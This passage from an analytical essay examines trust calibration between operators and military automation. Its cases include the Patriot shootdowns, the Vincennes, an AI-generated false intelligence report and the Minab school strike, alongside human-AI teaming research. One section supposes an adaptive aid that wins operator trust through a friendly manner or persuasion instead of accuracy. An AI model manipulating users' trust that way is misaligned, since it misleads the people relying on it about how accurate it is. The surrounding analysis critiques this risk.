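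Technical information about the causes of Auto-GCAS's early errors was the key to dealing with the uncertainty those errors created. Ho and colleagues found that pilots came to trust the system partly by attributing faults to hardware problems. A correct diagnosis of this kind is a good reason to keep trusting the system, because a broken sensor on one aircraft is little evidence of a problem in the rest of the fleet. But a false diagnosis could sound just as reassuring. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments, explaining why the aid might err raised trust even when the aid was poor.

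Words alone also do only so much to restore trust. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), a robot co-worker made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials worked worst. It is reasonable not to fully trust a robot that keeps making mistakes. The Air Force researchers did more than reassure pilots. They looked for cases in which Auto-GCAS interfered with flying and passed them to the people who could improve it, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*.

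### Machines that adapt to the operator's trust

De Visser and colleagues want calibration to be mutual, with person and machine continually adjusting to each other. This requires the machine to infer how much the operator trusts it, as do the cues that prompt recalibration. In one experiment they describe, people's electrical brain activity differed between watching a reliable algorithm and watching an unreliable one. Inferring one operator's trust during a mission is much harder than telling two conditions apart in a laboratory.

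The image classifier that learned how readily to ask each person for help adapted only its own requests. A machine could instead try to change the operator's opinion. De Visser and colleagues' model includes "relationship equity", a running balance of how partners have helped and burdened each other, including socially and emotionally. A friendly manner could add to this balance without making the classifier's labels more accurate. The model allows for deliberate attempts to hinder calibration as well as to aid it.

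A machine that truthfully reports its estimated accuracy can make the same mistake if the estimate is wrong. Suppose jamming has reduced an aid's accuracy to 60 per cent, but the aid still estimates it at 90. The operator has grown wary and estimates it at 70. The aid interprets the difference as undertrust and reassures the operator until they also estimate 90. The operator's overestimate has then grown from 10 points to 30.

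Adaptation can also make the machine's messages harder to interpret. If an aid displays more confidence to operators who doubt it, they can't learn what a given confidence figure means, because the figure depends partly on their own doubt. Designers could avoid this by adapting the timing of messages and the division of work while showing everyone the same confidence figure for the same evidence. They would also need to measure more than trust or acceptance, since both could rise simply because the aid has become more persuasive. An adaptive aid that deserves the added trust should raise RAIR without lowering RSR.

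## Command and procedure in military incidents

An adaptive aid can adjust to its operator only within limits that other people set. Before an air-defence operator sees a target labelled hostile, senior officers have decided whether the system fires by default, how many people share the work, who has to approve a launch, and what happens to anyone who makes a mistake. These decisions can determine what the operator does, whatever the operator thinks of the aid.

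### How an organisation sets reliance in advance

The system's default mode determines what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose an overloaded operator fails to respond in time to 10 of every 100 hostile labels. A system that fires unless someone objects will engage all ten of those tracks, while one that needs consent will engage none, even though the operator's opinion of the aid and attention to it are the same in both cases.

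Commanders also decide how many tracks each person watches, which affects how long that person has to check each one. They may add a second person to approve launches, but this helps less if each person counts on the other. For example, one careful operator who catches 70 per cent of wrong labels lets 30 per cent through, while two people who each relax and catch only 40 per cent let 36 per cent through (0.6 × 0.6), even if their mistakes are independent.

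Blame works on the operator's decision more directly. Let p be the chance that a hostile label is wrong, D the blame for failing to fire at a real missile, and F the blame for firing at a friendly aircraft. An operator who cares only about avoiding blame will follow the label when

(1 − p) × D > p × F

If the organisation punishes a missed missile ten times as severely as a friendly-fire death, this operator fires unless the chance of error exceeds 91 per cent. With the penalties reversed, the operator holds fire once the chance of error exceeds 9 per cent. An explanation can change the operator's estimate of that chance, but under the first set of penalties a rise from 5 to 60 per cent would not change the decision. Real operators care about more than blame, and they usually fear for their own lives too. Experiments such as the one with West Point cadets leave out both the blame and the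 danger.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

Patriot is an American surface-to-air missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. A small crew in a control vehicle then approves each launch or lets the system launch automatically. The US Army took Patriot to the 2003 Iraq war mainly to stop ballistic missiles.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both of the Tornado's crew. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its board of inquiry, describes how this happened. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw a symbol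 for a missile coming towards them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide.

The board identified several contributing causes. The second and third columns below are a judgement about each one, not the board's own finding.

| Cause | Would better reliability have removed it? | Would a better display or explanation have removed it? |
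|---|---|---|
| The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have | Yes | Possibly, by showing that a landing aircraft could fit them too |
| The Tornado's transponder did not reply, probably because of a fault | Yes, but in the aircraft | Possibly, through a warning in the cockpit |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two kinds of transponder query | No | Possibly, by showing that the crew had made only one kind of query |
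| The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace | No | No |
| The rules of engagement did not stop crews from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | No | No |
| The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | No | No |

The first row is good evidence for the technical answer. With tighter criteria, the crew would probably never have seen a missile symbol. But someone would have had to decide to narrow the criteria for this war and accept the risk of missing a weapon that Iraq was not supposed to have.

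A short message, such as "one query not sent", could also have helped with the missing codes. If the battery has made only one of two possible queries, a transponder's failure to reply is weaker evidence of an enemy. A crew can understand that message within a minute, but not a full account of how the software classifies missiles.

Waiting might have been the best check, because the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming for their own radar, so waiting seemed dangerous, and they had been trained to engage early.

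The Tornado case is therefore evidence about overreliance, though not necessarily about how much these soldiers trusted Patriot. A crew with serious private doubts might well have fired too, given the same symbol on the screen, the same lack of an identification reply, the same rules and the same minute to decide. The inquiry's strongest evidence is that the Army had taught crews to rely on the system.

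### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that Patriot crews had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had restricted how Patriot batteries could fire, and this battery's launchers were on standby. A ballistic missile track then appeared on the screen, probably because of interference between Patriot radars. An officer at the headquarters above the battery ordered the crew to bring the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a possible engagement. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at the track once the launchers were ready.

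Better reliability would have removed the first cause, the false track. A better display could have removed the second, but only by showing the system's state. Even a good explanation of why the software classified the track as a missile would not have included "launchers will fire when ready," which is level 1 information in the model of Chen and colleagues. The third cause was an order whose effect on the machine differed from what the officer meant. The restriction imposed after the Tornado incident was supposed to put people back in charge of firing, but it left the automatic mode on under the standby setting.

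If Scharre's account is right, nobody in the crew decided to rely on Patriot's classification at the moment of launch. The missiles would have launched even if the crew had completely distrusted the track. The incident was mainly a failure of procedure and of awareness of the system's mode, so it provides little evidence about operator trust.

### Why the Army ran Patriot this way

Automatic operation made sense for the war Patriot's designers had in mind, because a battery facing dozens of missiles at once can't wait for a person to consider each one. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the war in Iraq was very different. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, apparently all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

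Those numbers affect how likely a missile label is to be correct. Suppose the software mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it would produce about four false missile labels. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all missile labels would be false. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, fewer than one in 200 would be false. A crew that had learned how much to trust the software in the second war would trust it far too much in the first.

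The Defense Science Board also found that the system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly. Exercises had exposed this weakness many times before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Reliability was an organisational problem in this case, because engineers knew about the fault but nobody had decided to pay for a solution.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, puts more weight on the crews' preparation. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argue that automation had turned Patriot operators from controllers into supervisors, and that the Army had not worked out what a supervisor needs to know or trained anyone to do the job. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley adds that crews learned mostly through routine drills, and that the Army's personnel system reassigned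 them before they became experts. He concludes that a system operated by an inadequately trained crew is in effect "fully automated", even if a person has to press the button.

Hawley's argument fits the Tornado inquiry well, but it rests on a small number of accidents, and no one has compared crews trained in his way with ordinary crews in combat. A more expert crew would still have lacked the codes and radios. More expertise could also be dangerous, since a crew that pauses to question a missile symbol will sometimes pause over a real missile. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator involvement, but said it would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

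### The USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

Fifteen years earlier, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had made the opposite mistake about their equipment. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation and compared the system's recordings with what the crew remembered. According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily after leaving Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport, but several people in the ship's control room reported that it was descending and accelerating towards them. Its transponder gave a civilian code, but one operator had briefly seen a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought this code probably came from another aircraft at the airport, because the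 operator had not moved the query to follow the airliner.

Fogarty concluded that after the report of an F-14, a key crew member unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. The captain was directing a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. After first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat, the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire, and relied on what people in the room were calling out.

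*Criticality of data quality as exemplified in two disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) identifies another possible source of the error. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to a different aircraft, which was descending. Someone who looked up the old number would have read out a correct altitude for the wrong aircraft. On that account, the crew member trusted the system and still reported that flight 655 was descending when Aegis had recorded it climbing. The error doesn't seem to be underreliance, because nobody seems to have looked at the correct altitude and decided that Aegis was wrong.

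The system tracked the aircraft correctly, so more reliable tracking would not have helped, but a clearer display probably would have. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens. An upward arrow beside the track might have let a dozen people contradict the report that the aircraft was descending.

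The captain of the *Vincennes* also had a recent example of the danger of waiting. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired back, and the Navy removed its captain from command. It did not discipline the captain of the *Vincennes* for shooting down an airliner. In the formula, D was larger than F. Two cases can't prove that fear of blame influenced the decision, and a captain who believes a fighter is about to attack has enough reason to fire anyway. But improving Aegis would not have changed those incentives.

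The Patriot and *Vincennes* crews both shot down aircraft that were not hostile, but the Patriot crew accepted the system's wrong classification, while the *Vincennes* crew relied on what people were saying instead of the system's correct altitude record. A general instruction to trust the system less could have saved the Tornado, but it would have given the *Vincennes* crew even less reason to check the altitude.

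### The report about a Chinese ship, spring 2026

Unlike the people who fired in the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases, commanders in a recent case apparently did not know that a machine was supplying their information. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because of intelligence that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

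*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts the incident as CNN's sources described it. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report circulated within the military. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report, found out where its conclusion came from and stopped the operation.

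This account rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responsible commented. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also reported no immediate response from US Central Command.

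Even if every detail is right, the story shows only that the analyst relied on the chatbot by passing on its wrong answer, not how much the analyst trusted it. The analyst may have considered the chatbot dependable and seen no need to check. But a sceptical analyst might have sent the same report because a deadline was close, the intercepts were hard to interpret, or someone more senior was supposed to verify it. The analyst may even have checked the answer and made the same mistake. Only the first of these possibilities is overtrust, and each calls for a different remedy.

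The evidence about the commanders is better, but it concerns their trust in a type of document. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Suppose that for years 95 in 100 reports in this format had been sound, because analysts had to read the evidence to write them. A commander who learned to trust the format would have been well calibrated. Once AI can produce the same format without anyone reading the evidence, that record no longer applies, and the commander has no way to know this.

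A chatbot that identified the cargo correctly would have prevented the scare. An explanation quoting the line of the manifest behind the chatbot's conclusion might also have prevented it, if the analyst had checked the quotation against the manifest. To help the commanders as well, the finished report would have had to include the quotation and state that AI had drawn the conclusion. That depends on rules about what reports must contain. CNN reported that different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Its sources also described similar earlier errors.

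The last check worked, but only just in time. Officials apparently examined the evidence closely once an armed boarding was imminent and the consequences of a mistake were obvious. Checking before the report circulated would have been easier and safer, but at that stage no single reader could see what the report would lead to. The case is some evidence of overreliance by an analyst, and stronger evidence that the organisation lacked a procedure for tracing a claim to its source.

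### The school in Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the same war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts differ. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

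President Trump suggested that Iran or another country had fired the missile. Within two weeks, two sources told Reuters (2026) that the strike might have resulted from outdated American targeting data. A US official and another person confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to the US military, and the Post described an intelligence error as the probable cause.

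The most specific account of that error comes from the Los Angeles Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which still classed it as a naval facility. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The New York Times (2026) adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may be one reason the old entry remained.

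A second failure concerned warnings that did reach people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report citing three sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", which contributed directly to the strike.

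If they are right, the platform showed that the evidence was old, which is a form of transparency that designers often recommend. As in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, people then need a rule for deciding when a report is too old to use. A military command can set one by refusing to approve any target whose evidence has passed a certain age. Without such a rule, busy people may dismiss an alert about the evidence's age.

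The pace of targeting made dismissal more likely. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. The Decoder cites reports of roughly 1,000 suggested targets on the first day and more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. If an analyst needed two hours to re-verify one old target, 50 analysts working 40-hour weeks would need one week to re-verify 1,000 targets and three weeks for 3,000. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 there were hardly any people to fill the posts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

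### What AI contributed to the Minab strike

The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, says it searches satellite images, drone footage, social media and other data for people and objects of interest. The system incorporates Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Published accounts disagree about Claude's role in targeting. The Decoder says Claude suggested the roughly 1,000 first-day targets, while The New York Times says Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators examined whether AI or other data-processing software had caused the mistake.

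Bloomberg published the fullest investigation in September 2026, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports Bloomberg's findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The cuts were to the office responsible for protecting civilians, and the military had used AI for work that once took human analysts hours. Erfan writes for an openly partisan publication, and the headline overstates these findings, which list AI as one cause among several.

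| Reported failure | Reported by | Could it have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note never reached the target database | Los Angeles Times, in The Decoder | Yes |
| Officials ignored alerts about old intelligence | CNN, in The New Arab | Yes |
| Too few people to review targets and protect civilians | Bloomberg, in Erfan | Yes, though AI may have made the cuts seem safe |
| Overreliance on AI | Bloomberg, in Erfan | No |

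A more accurate AI might have made no difference. If Maven took the building's classification from the official database, it could have reported that classification correctly and still pointed to a school. Its explanation, "listed as a naval facility", would have been faithful and easy to understand, but the listing itself would have been wrong. An operator could have discovered the mistake only by checking sources outside the database, such as recent images or the analyst's note.

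AI may still have contributed by speeding up targeting. A military that can generate a thousand targets in a day needs either many more reviewers or much less review per target. "Overreliance on AI" can therefore describe a staffing decision as much as what operators believe about the system. The reported evidence doesn't show what the people who approved this target thought of Maven, or whether they saw its output. On present evidence, Minab was mainly a failure of data and procedure, with a plausible but disputed contribution from AI.

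The Pentagon's findings could change that judgement, but they were still unpublished in mid-October 2026. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported pressure from Congress in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), both strongly critical of the administration, relayed news that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. In an earlier CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen cited three sources who said leaders had gone months without ordering a standard intelligence review of the strike. Such delays also keep feedback from the people who develop targets.

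Target review already included an optional step called vetting, in which specialists check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting. This entry would have been correct in a more reliable database, but a compulsory check of old entries might have caught both this error and others like it.

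The Decoder reports that the Pentagon later announced an initiative for agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Some targeting experts also hope to connect the databases and automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps, so that software can flag anomalies for a person to review. Connecting the databases could have brought the 2019 note to the people choosing targets, and a map that marked the school would have given them another reason to stop. But the software would still only produce an alert, and officials had reportedly already ignored alerts about this kind of target. Whether the next alert stops a strike depends on whether someone has time to investigate it and whether the rules let the strike go ahead in the meantime.

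## Holistic accounts of trust and the objections to them

If staffing and rules can determine whether anyone acts on a warning, improving the software that issues it may not be enough. Konaev and colleagues similarly argue, mostly from research on individual operators, that better technology is necessary but not sufficient for well-calibrated trust in military AI.

### The case that technology is not sufficient

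Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Armed forces benefit from AI only if operators trust it about as much as it deserves.
2. Trust is not a property of the machine. It depends on how a particular operator experiences the machine's behaviour.
3. That experience depends on the human, the machine and the interaction between them, and each of these affects the others.
4. Features that produce appropriate trust in one team may therefore fail to do so with new operators or in new conditions.

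The argument depends mainly on its fourth step, and there is evidence for that step. West Point cadets and members of the public got the same kind of advice about aircraft, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. This shows that a given machine can produce different results with different people, but not that a better machine couldn't shrink the difference. The argument therefore refutes the claim that good technology guarantees appropriate trust in every operator, but leaves open whether good technology is enough for most trained operators most of the time.

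The claim that better technology is necessary also needs qualifying. An operator who ignores an aid because they know it is poor is trusting it appropriately, so appropriate trust doesn't require a reliable aid, although a useful aid must be reliable. Explanations may not be necessary even for an aid to be useful. Konaev and colleagues themselves cite a study of reconnaissance missions in which a robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust when the robot was capable and reliable.

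They also argue that American military research has concentrated on the machine. In the 2020 research budgets of the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, they found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3 per cent) and 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8 per cent). In a footnote, they add that the descriptions of other components used words such as "assurance", "reliability" and "explainability", which bear on trust but don't mean the same thing.

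The count is weak evidence of neglect, because a project might study how tired operators divide their attention without mentioning trust, or mention trust without testing any people. Counting the projects that measure how people perform with the system would be more informative.

### Purpose, data, organisation and goals

In *Trust in AI: Rethinking Future Command*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) list five things that people in a military, not only operators, have to trust: the purpose of using AI, the data it receives, the way it processes that data, its outputs, and the organisation around it. They consider the organisation the hardest of the five and arguably the most important.

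The best example offered for holistic accounts of trust comes from the French Army. When it introduced machines to pack parachutes, the parachute regiments lost confidence in their equipment. The army then had a machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed, which helped to restore confidence. The machine was no more reliable than before, and nobody had to explain how it worked. But the soldiers had good evidence that they could trust it, because the person who knew it best was willing to risk death by relying on it.

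Balis and O'Neill say that the five kinds of trust multiply, so that if one is zero, overall trust is zero. Taken literally, this means that someone who trusts each of the five at 0.9 has an overall trust of only 0.59. They offer no way of measuring the five levels, so the claim is better read as a warning that strength in one area can't make up for failure in another. That is plausible as an account of whether a system deserves trust, since accurate processing could not have corrected the old database entry for the school in Minab. It is less plausible as a description of how people trust, since the commanders who nearly had a Chinese ship boarded apparently did not know that AI had contributed to the report they received. They can't have had an opinion of the AI's data or methods, but they relied on its output.

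The National Academies committee points out that most research on trust assumes a person and a machine are working towards the same goal. In a fast-changing operation, however, the machine may have information that the operator lacks, and its advice may serve a wider goal. Suppose an aid advises a battery to hold fire on an approaching missile because another battery is better placed to stop it. The operator sees only the missile and may reject the correct advice. Making the aid more accurate wouldn't help, but showing the operator the other battery's plan might, as might a standing rule about which battery fires first.

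The committee also suggests that distrust may be more than a low level of trust. An operator who thinks an aid is mediocre will discount its labels. One who suspects the enemy has hacked it will look for signs of an attack, and may stop using it even when it performs well. A questionnaire that runs from "no trust" to "full trust" doesn't distinguish between these two operators, although one needs better evidence about the aid's accuracy and the other needs a security check.

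### Soldiers as handlers

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) builds on Wood's earlier comparison with assault dogs. It proposes that soldiers act as "handlers" of opaque AI systems, relying more on long familiarity than on explanations.

Under this proposal, handlers would start work before the system was finished. They would learn which data the engineers were using to train it, watch it make mistakes, see how the engineers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether it was safe to use and bear responsibility for the result. Afterwards, they would have a say in any retraining and help technicians find faults. A handler who had spent weeks testing an identification aid on difficult cases might know which of its labels to doubt.

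Wood accepts that machines differ from dogs in important ways. One fault can spread through a network of machines, and an enemy can poison a machine's training data. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. One possible solution is to pair the soldier with a program that engineers can load into different vehicles, so that the soldier can accept losing a vehicle.

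The weak point of this account is the "feel" that handlers are supposed to acquire. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners who know their animals well are not always better at predicting what the animals will do. If familiarity raises trust faster than it improves prediction, it will produce overtrust. In Mosier's flight simulations, the most experienced airline pilots were, if anything, less likely to notice that the automation had failed.

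However, Wood's handlers, unlike those pilots, would make the system fail on purpose and see what happens. That would give them feedback that routine use of a reliable system seldom provides. The proposal therefore seems stronger as a plan for training than as a theory of trust. Researchers could test it by giving two groups equal time with an aid. One group would use the finished product, and the other would try to break it during development. The researchers would then compare how many of the aid's errors each group caught in unfamiliar conditions. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

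Making handlers responsible could also discourage them from using the system even when it would save lives, if they are blamed for its mistakes but not for leaving it switched off.

### When a person makes a good system worse

Engineers can object that focusing on the operator solves the wrong problem. If the system is good enough, the operator may do best not to intervene.

This reply grows stronger as systems improve. Take the earlier aircraft example, with a 90 per cent accurate aid and an 80 per cent accurate operator. Over 1,000 labels, an operator who always followed their own judgement would correct 80 of the aid's errors but spoil 180 correct labels. An operator who makes half of those 80 corrections improves on the aid's accuracy only by spoiling fewer than 40 of the 180, or 22 per cent. With a 99 per cent accurate aid, the operator could correct only 8 errors and could spoil 198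 correct labels. An operator who makes half of those corrections must then spoil fewer than 4 of the 198, or about 2 per cent, to improve on the aid.

Experiments support this on average. The review that Mishra and colleagues cited, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two partners. When the person was the better partner, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference.

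Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the aid. If so, expertise in identifying aircraft may improve an operator's judgement of the aid more than any lesson about AI.

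The first analysis dealt mostly with older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched the literature, chose 420 papers and extracted the results.

| Performance of person and AI together | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
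| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

(Figures are in standard deviations.)

More capable AI has evidently not eliminated the shortfall. The second row for 2026 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone but, as with the used cars, this may only be because people followed a better AI more often. Combinations also did better, by both comparisons, when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain them.

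Two other results support the engineers' view. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a forecasting tournament about new ventures, combining the best human's predictions with the best model's did not improve on the model alone, though the people and models never worked together. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar about 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its findings too little weight.

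Rajpurkar's remedy is to have the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, with clinicians seeing the AI's assessment only when they are unsure. An air-defence version would let the aid label clear cases without review and pass the rest to the operator.

This might well work better than asking the operator to approve everything. But someone still has to decide how confident the aid must be before it acts alone, and in which conditions its confidence figures are reliable. If the operator no longer makes individual decisions, the commander who switches on the automatic mode has to decide whether to trust it, as in the Army's use of Patriot. The commander makes that choice less often and with more time, so testing and records can inform it more. The choice is also more dangerous, because one mistake affects every label until someone notices.

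### Teams that did better than the machine

Some teams did better than either partner, despite the average losses. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed results from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, people got 55.5 per cent right, the stronger model 71 per cent and the weaker one 39 per cent. People improved by an estimated 24 percentage points with the stronger model and 16 with the weaker one, and in both cases the pair outperformed either partner alone. People improved even on questions the model could not answer by itself.

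Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but couldn't ask it anything. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with AI did worse than people without it. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of experiments used different tasks and people, but it suggests that being able to question a machine may matter more than reading its explanation. Being able to ask questions would help planners more than operators who have only seconds to judge a label.

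They also found that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. The two correlated at no more than about 0.64, so the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Those who seemed better at working out what information the model had did better with it, but no better alone. This supports the holistic claim that operators affect the outcome in ways that neither the machine nor ordinary expertise explains, but it doesn't show that an army could teach the skill. Both models were far weaker than those available in late 2026, and a stronger model leaves less for a person to add.

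Feedback may explain some of the difference between good and bad human–AI combinations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants completed about 30 trials in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

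When people got explanations but no feedback, person and system together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the combination did better by 0.30, although this estimate rests on only 24 results and the true figure could be below zero. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so some other difference between the ten papers could explain the pattern. If the pattern is real, explanations help people who can find out when the explanations are misleading, but harm people who can't.

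These findings weaken the engineers' conclusion without refuting it. Many of the experiments in which people made good advice worse tested novices on an unfamiliar machine and gave them no chance to learn. Military operators train for longer, but in combat they may not find out whether a label was right for months, if ever. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI. It also found that these benefits depended on how well the system fitted the task and the workflow, on training, and on calibrated trust. However, most of the studies measured short-term performance on single tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether patients did better.

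### Whether anyone can engineer the human side

Engineers also reply that, even if the human side matters, money may go further when it is spent on the machine. A software fix reaches every copy of a system at once and lasts, whereas training has to start again with each recruit and people forget it. Commanders also can't choose their operators' temperaments or guarantee them a night's sleep.

This argument about budgets is serious, but it treats the two sides as more separate than they are. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, give examples of people changing their behaviour when engineers make a machine safer. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front, and drivers with adaptive cruise control were more likely to look at a phone. An engineer who ignores this will overestimate how much safety the improvement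 adds.

Engineers can also design for human limits. Some carmakers use cameras to check that the driver is watching the road while the automation steers. Christianson and colleagues want armed forces to monitor operators as well as machines, teach operators about their tendency to take more risks with equipment they think is safe, and introduce AI in training before relying on it in operations. Because skills fade under automation, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that designers treat human attention as scarce from the start, for instance by limiting what the system may do without approval so that it asks for a person's judgement only when necessary.

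*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the records to judge staff. An operator who knows that a commander will see every override may stop overriding.

### Does a list of factors predict anything?

A holistic account can seem impossible to refute. If trust depends on the machine, the operator, their interaction and the organisation, then any result fits. A proponent can credit the display when an explanation improves performance and blame poor training when it doesn't. An account that fits every outcome can't help a designer choose between designs before they are tested.

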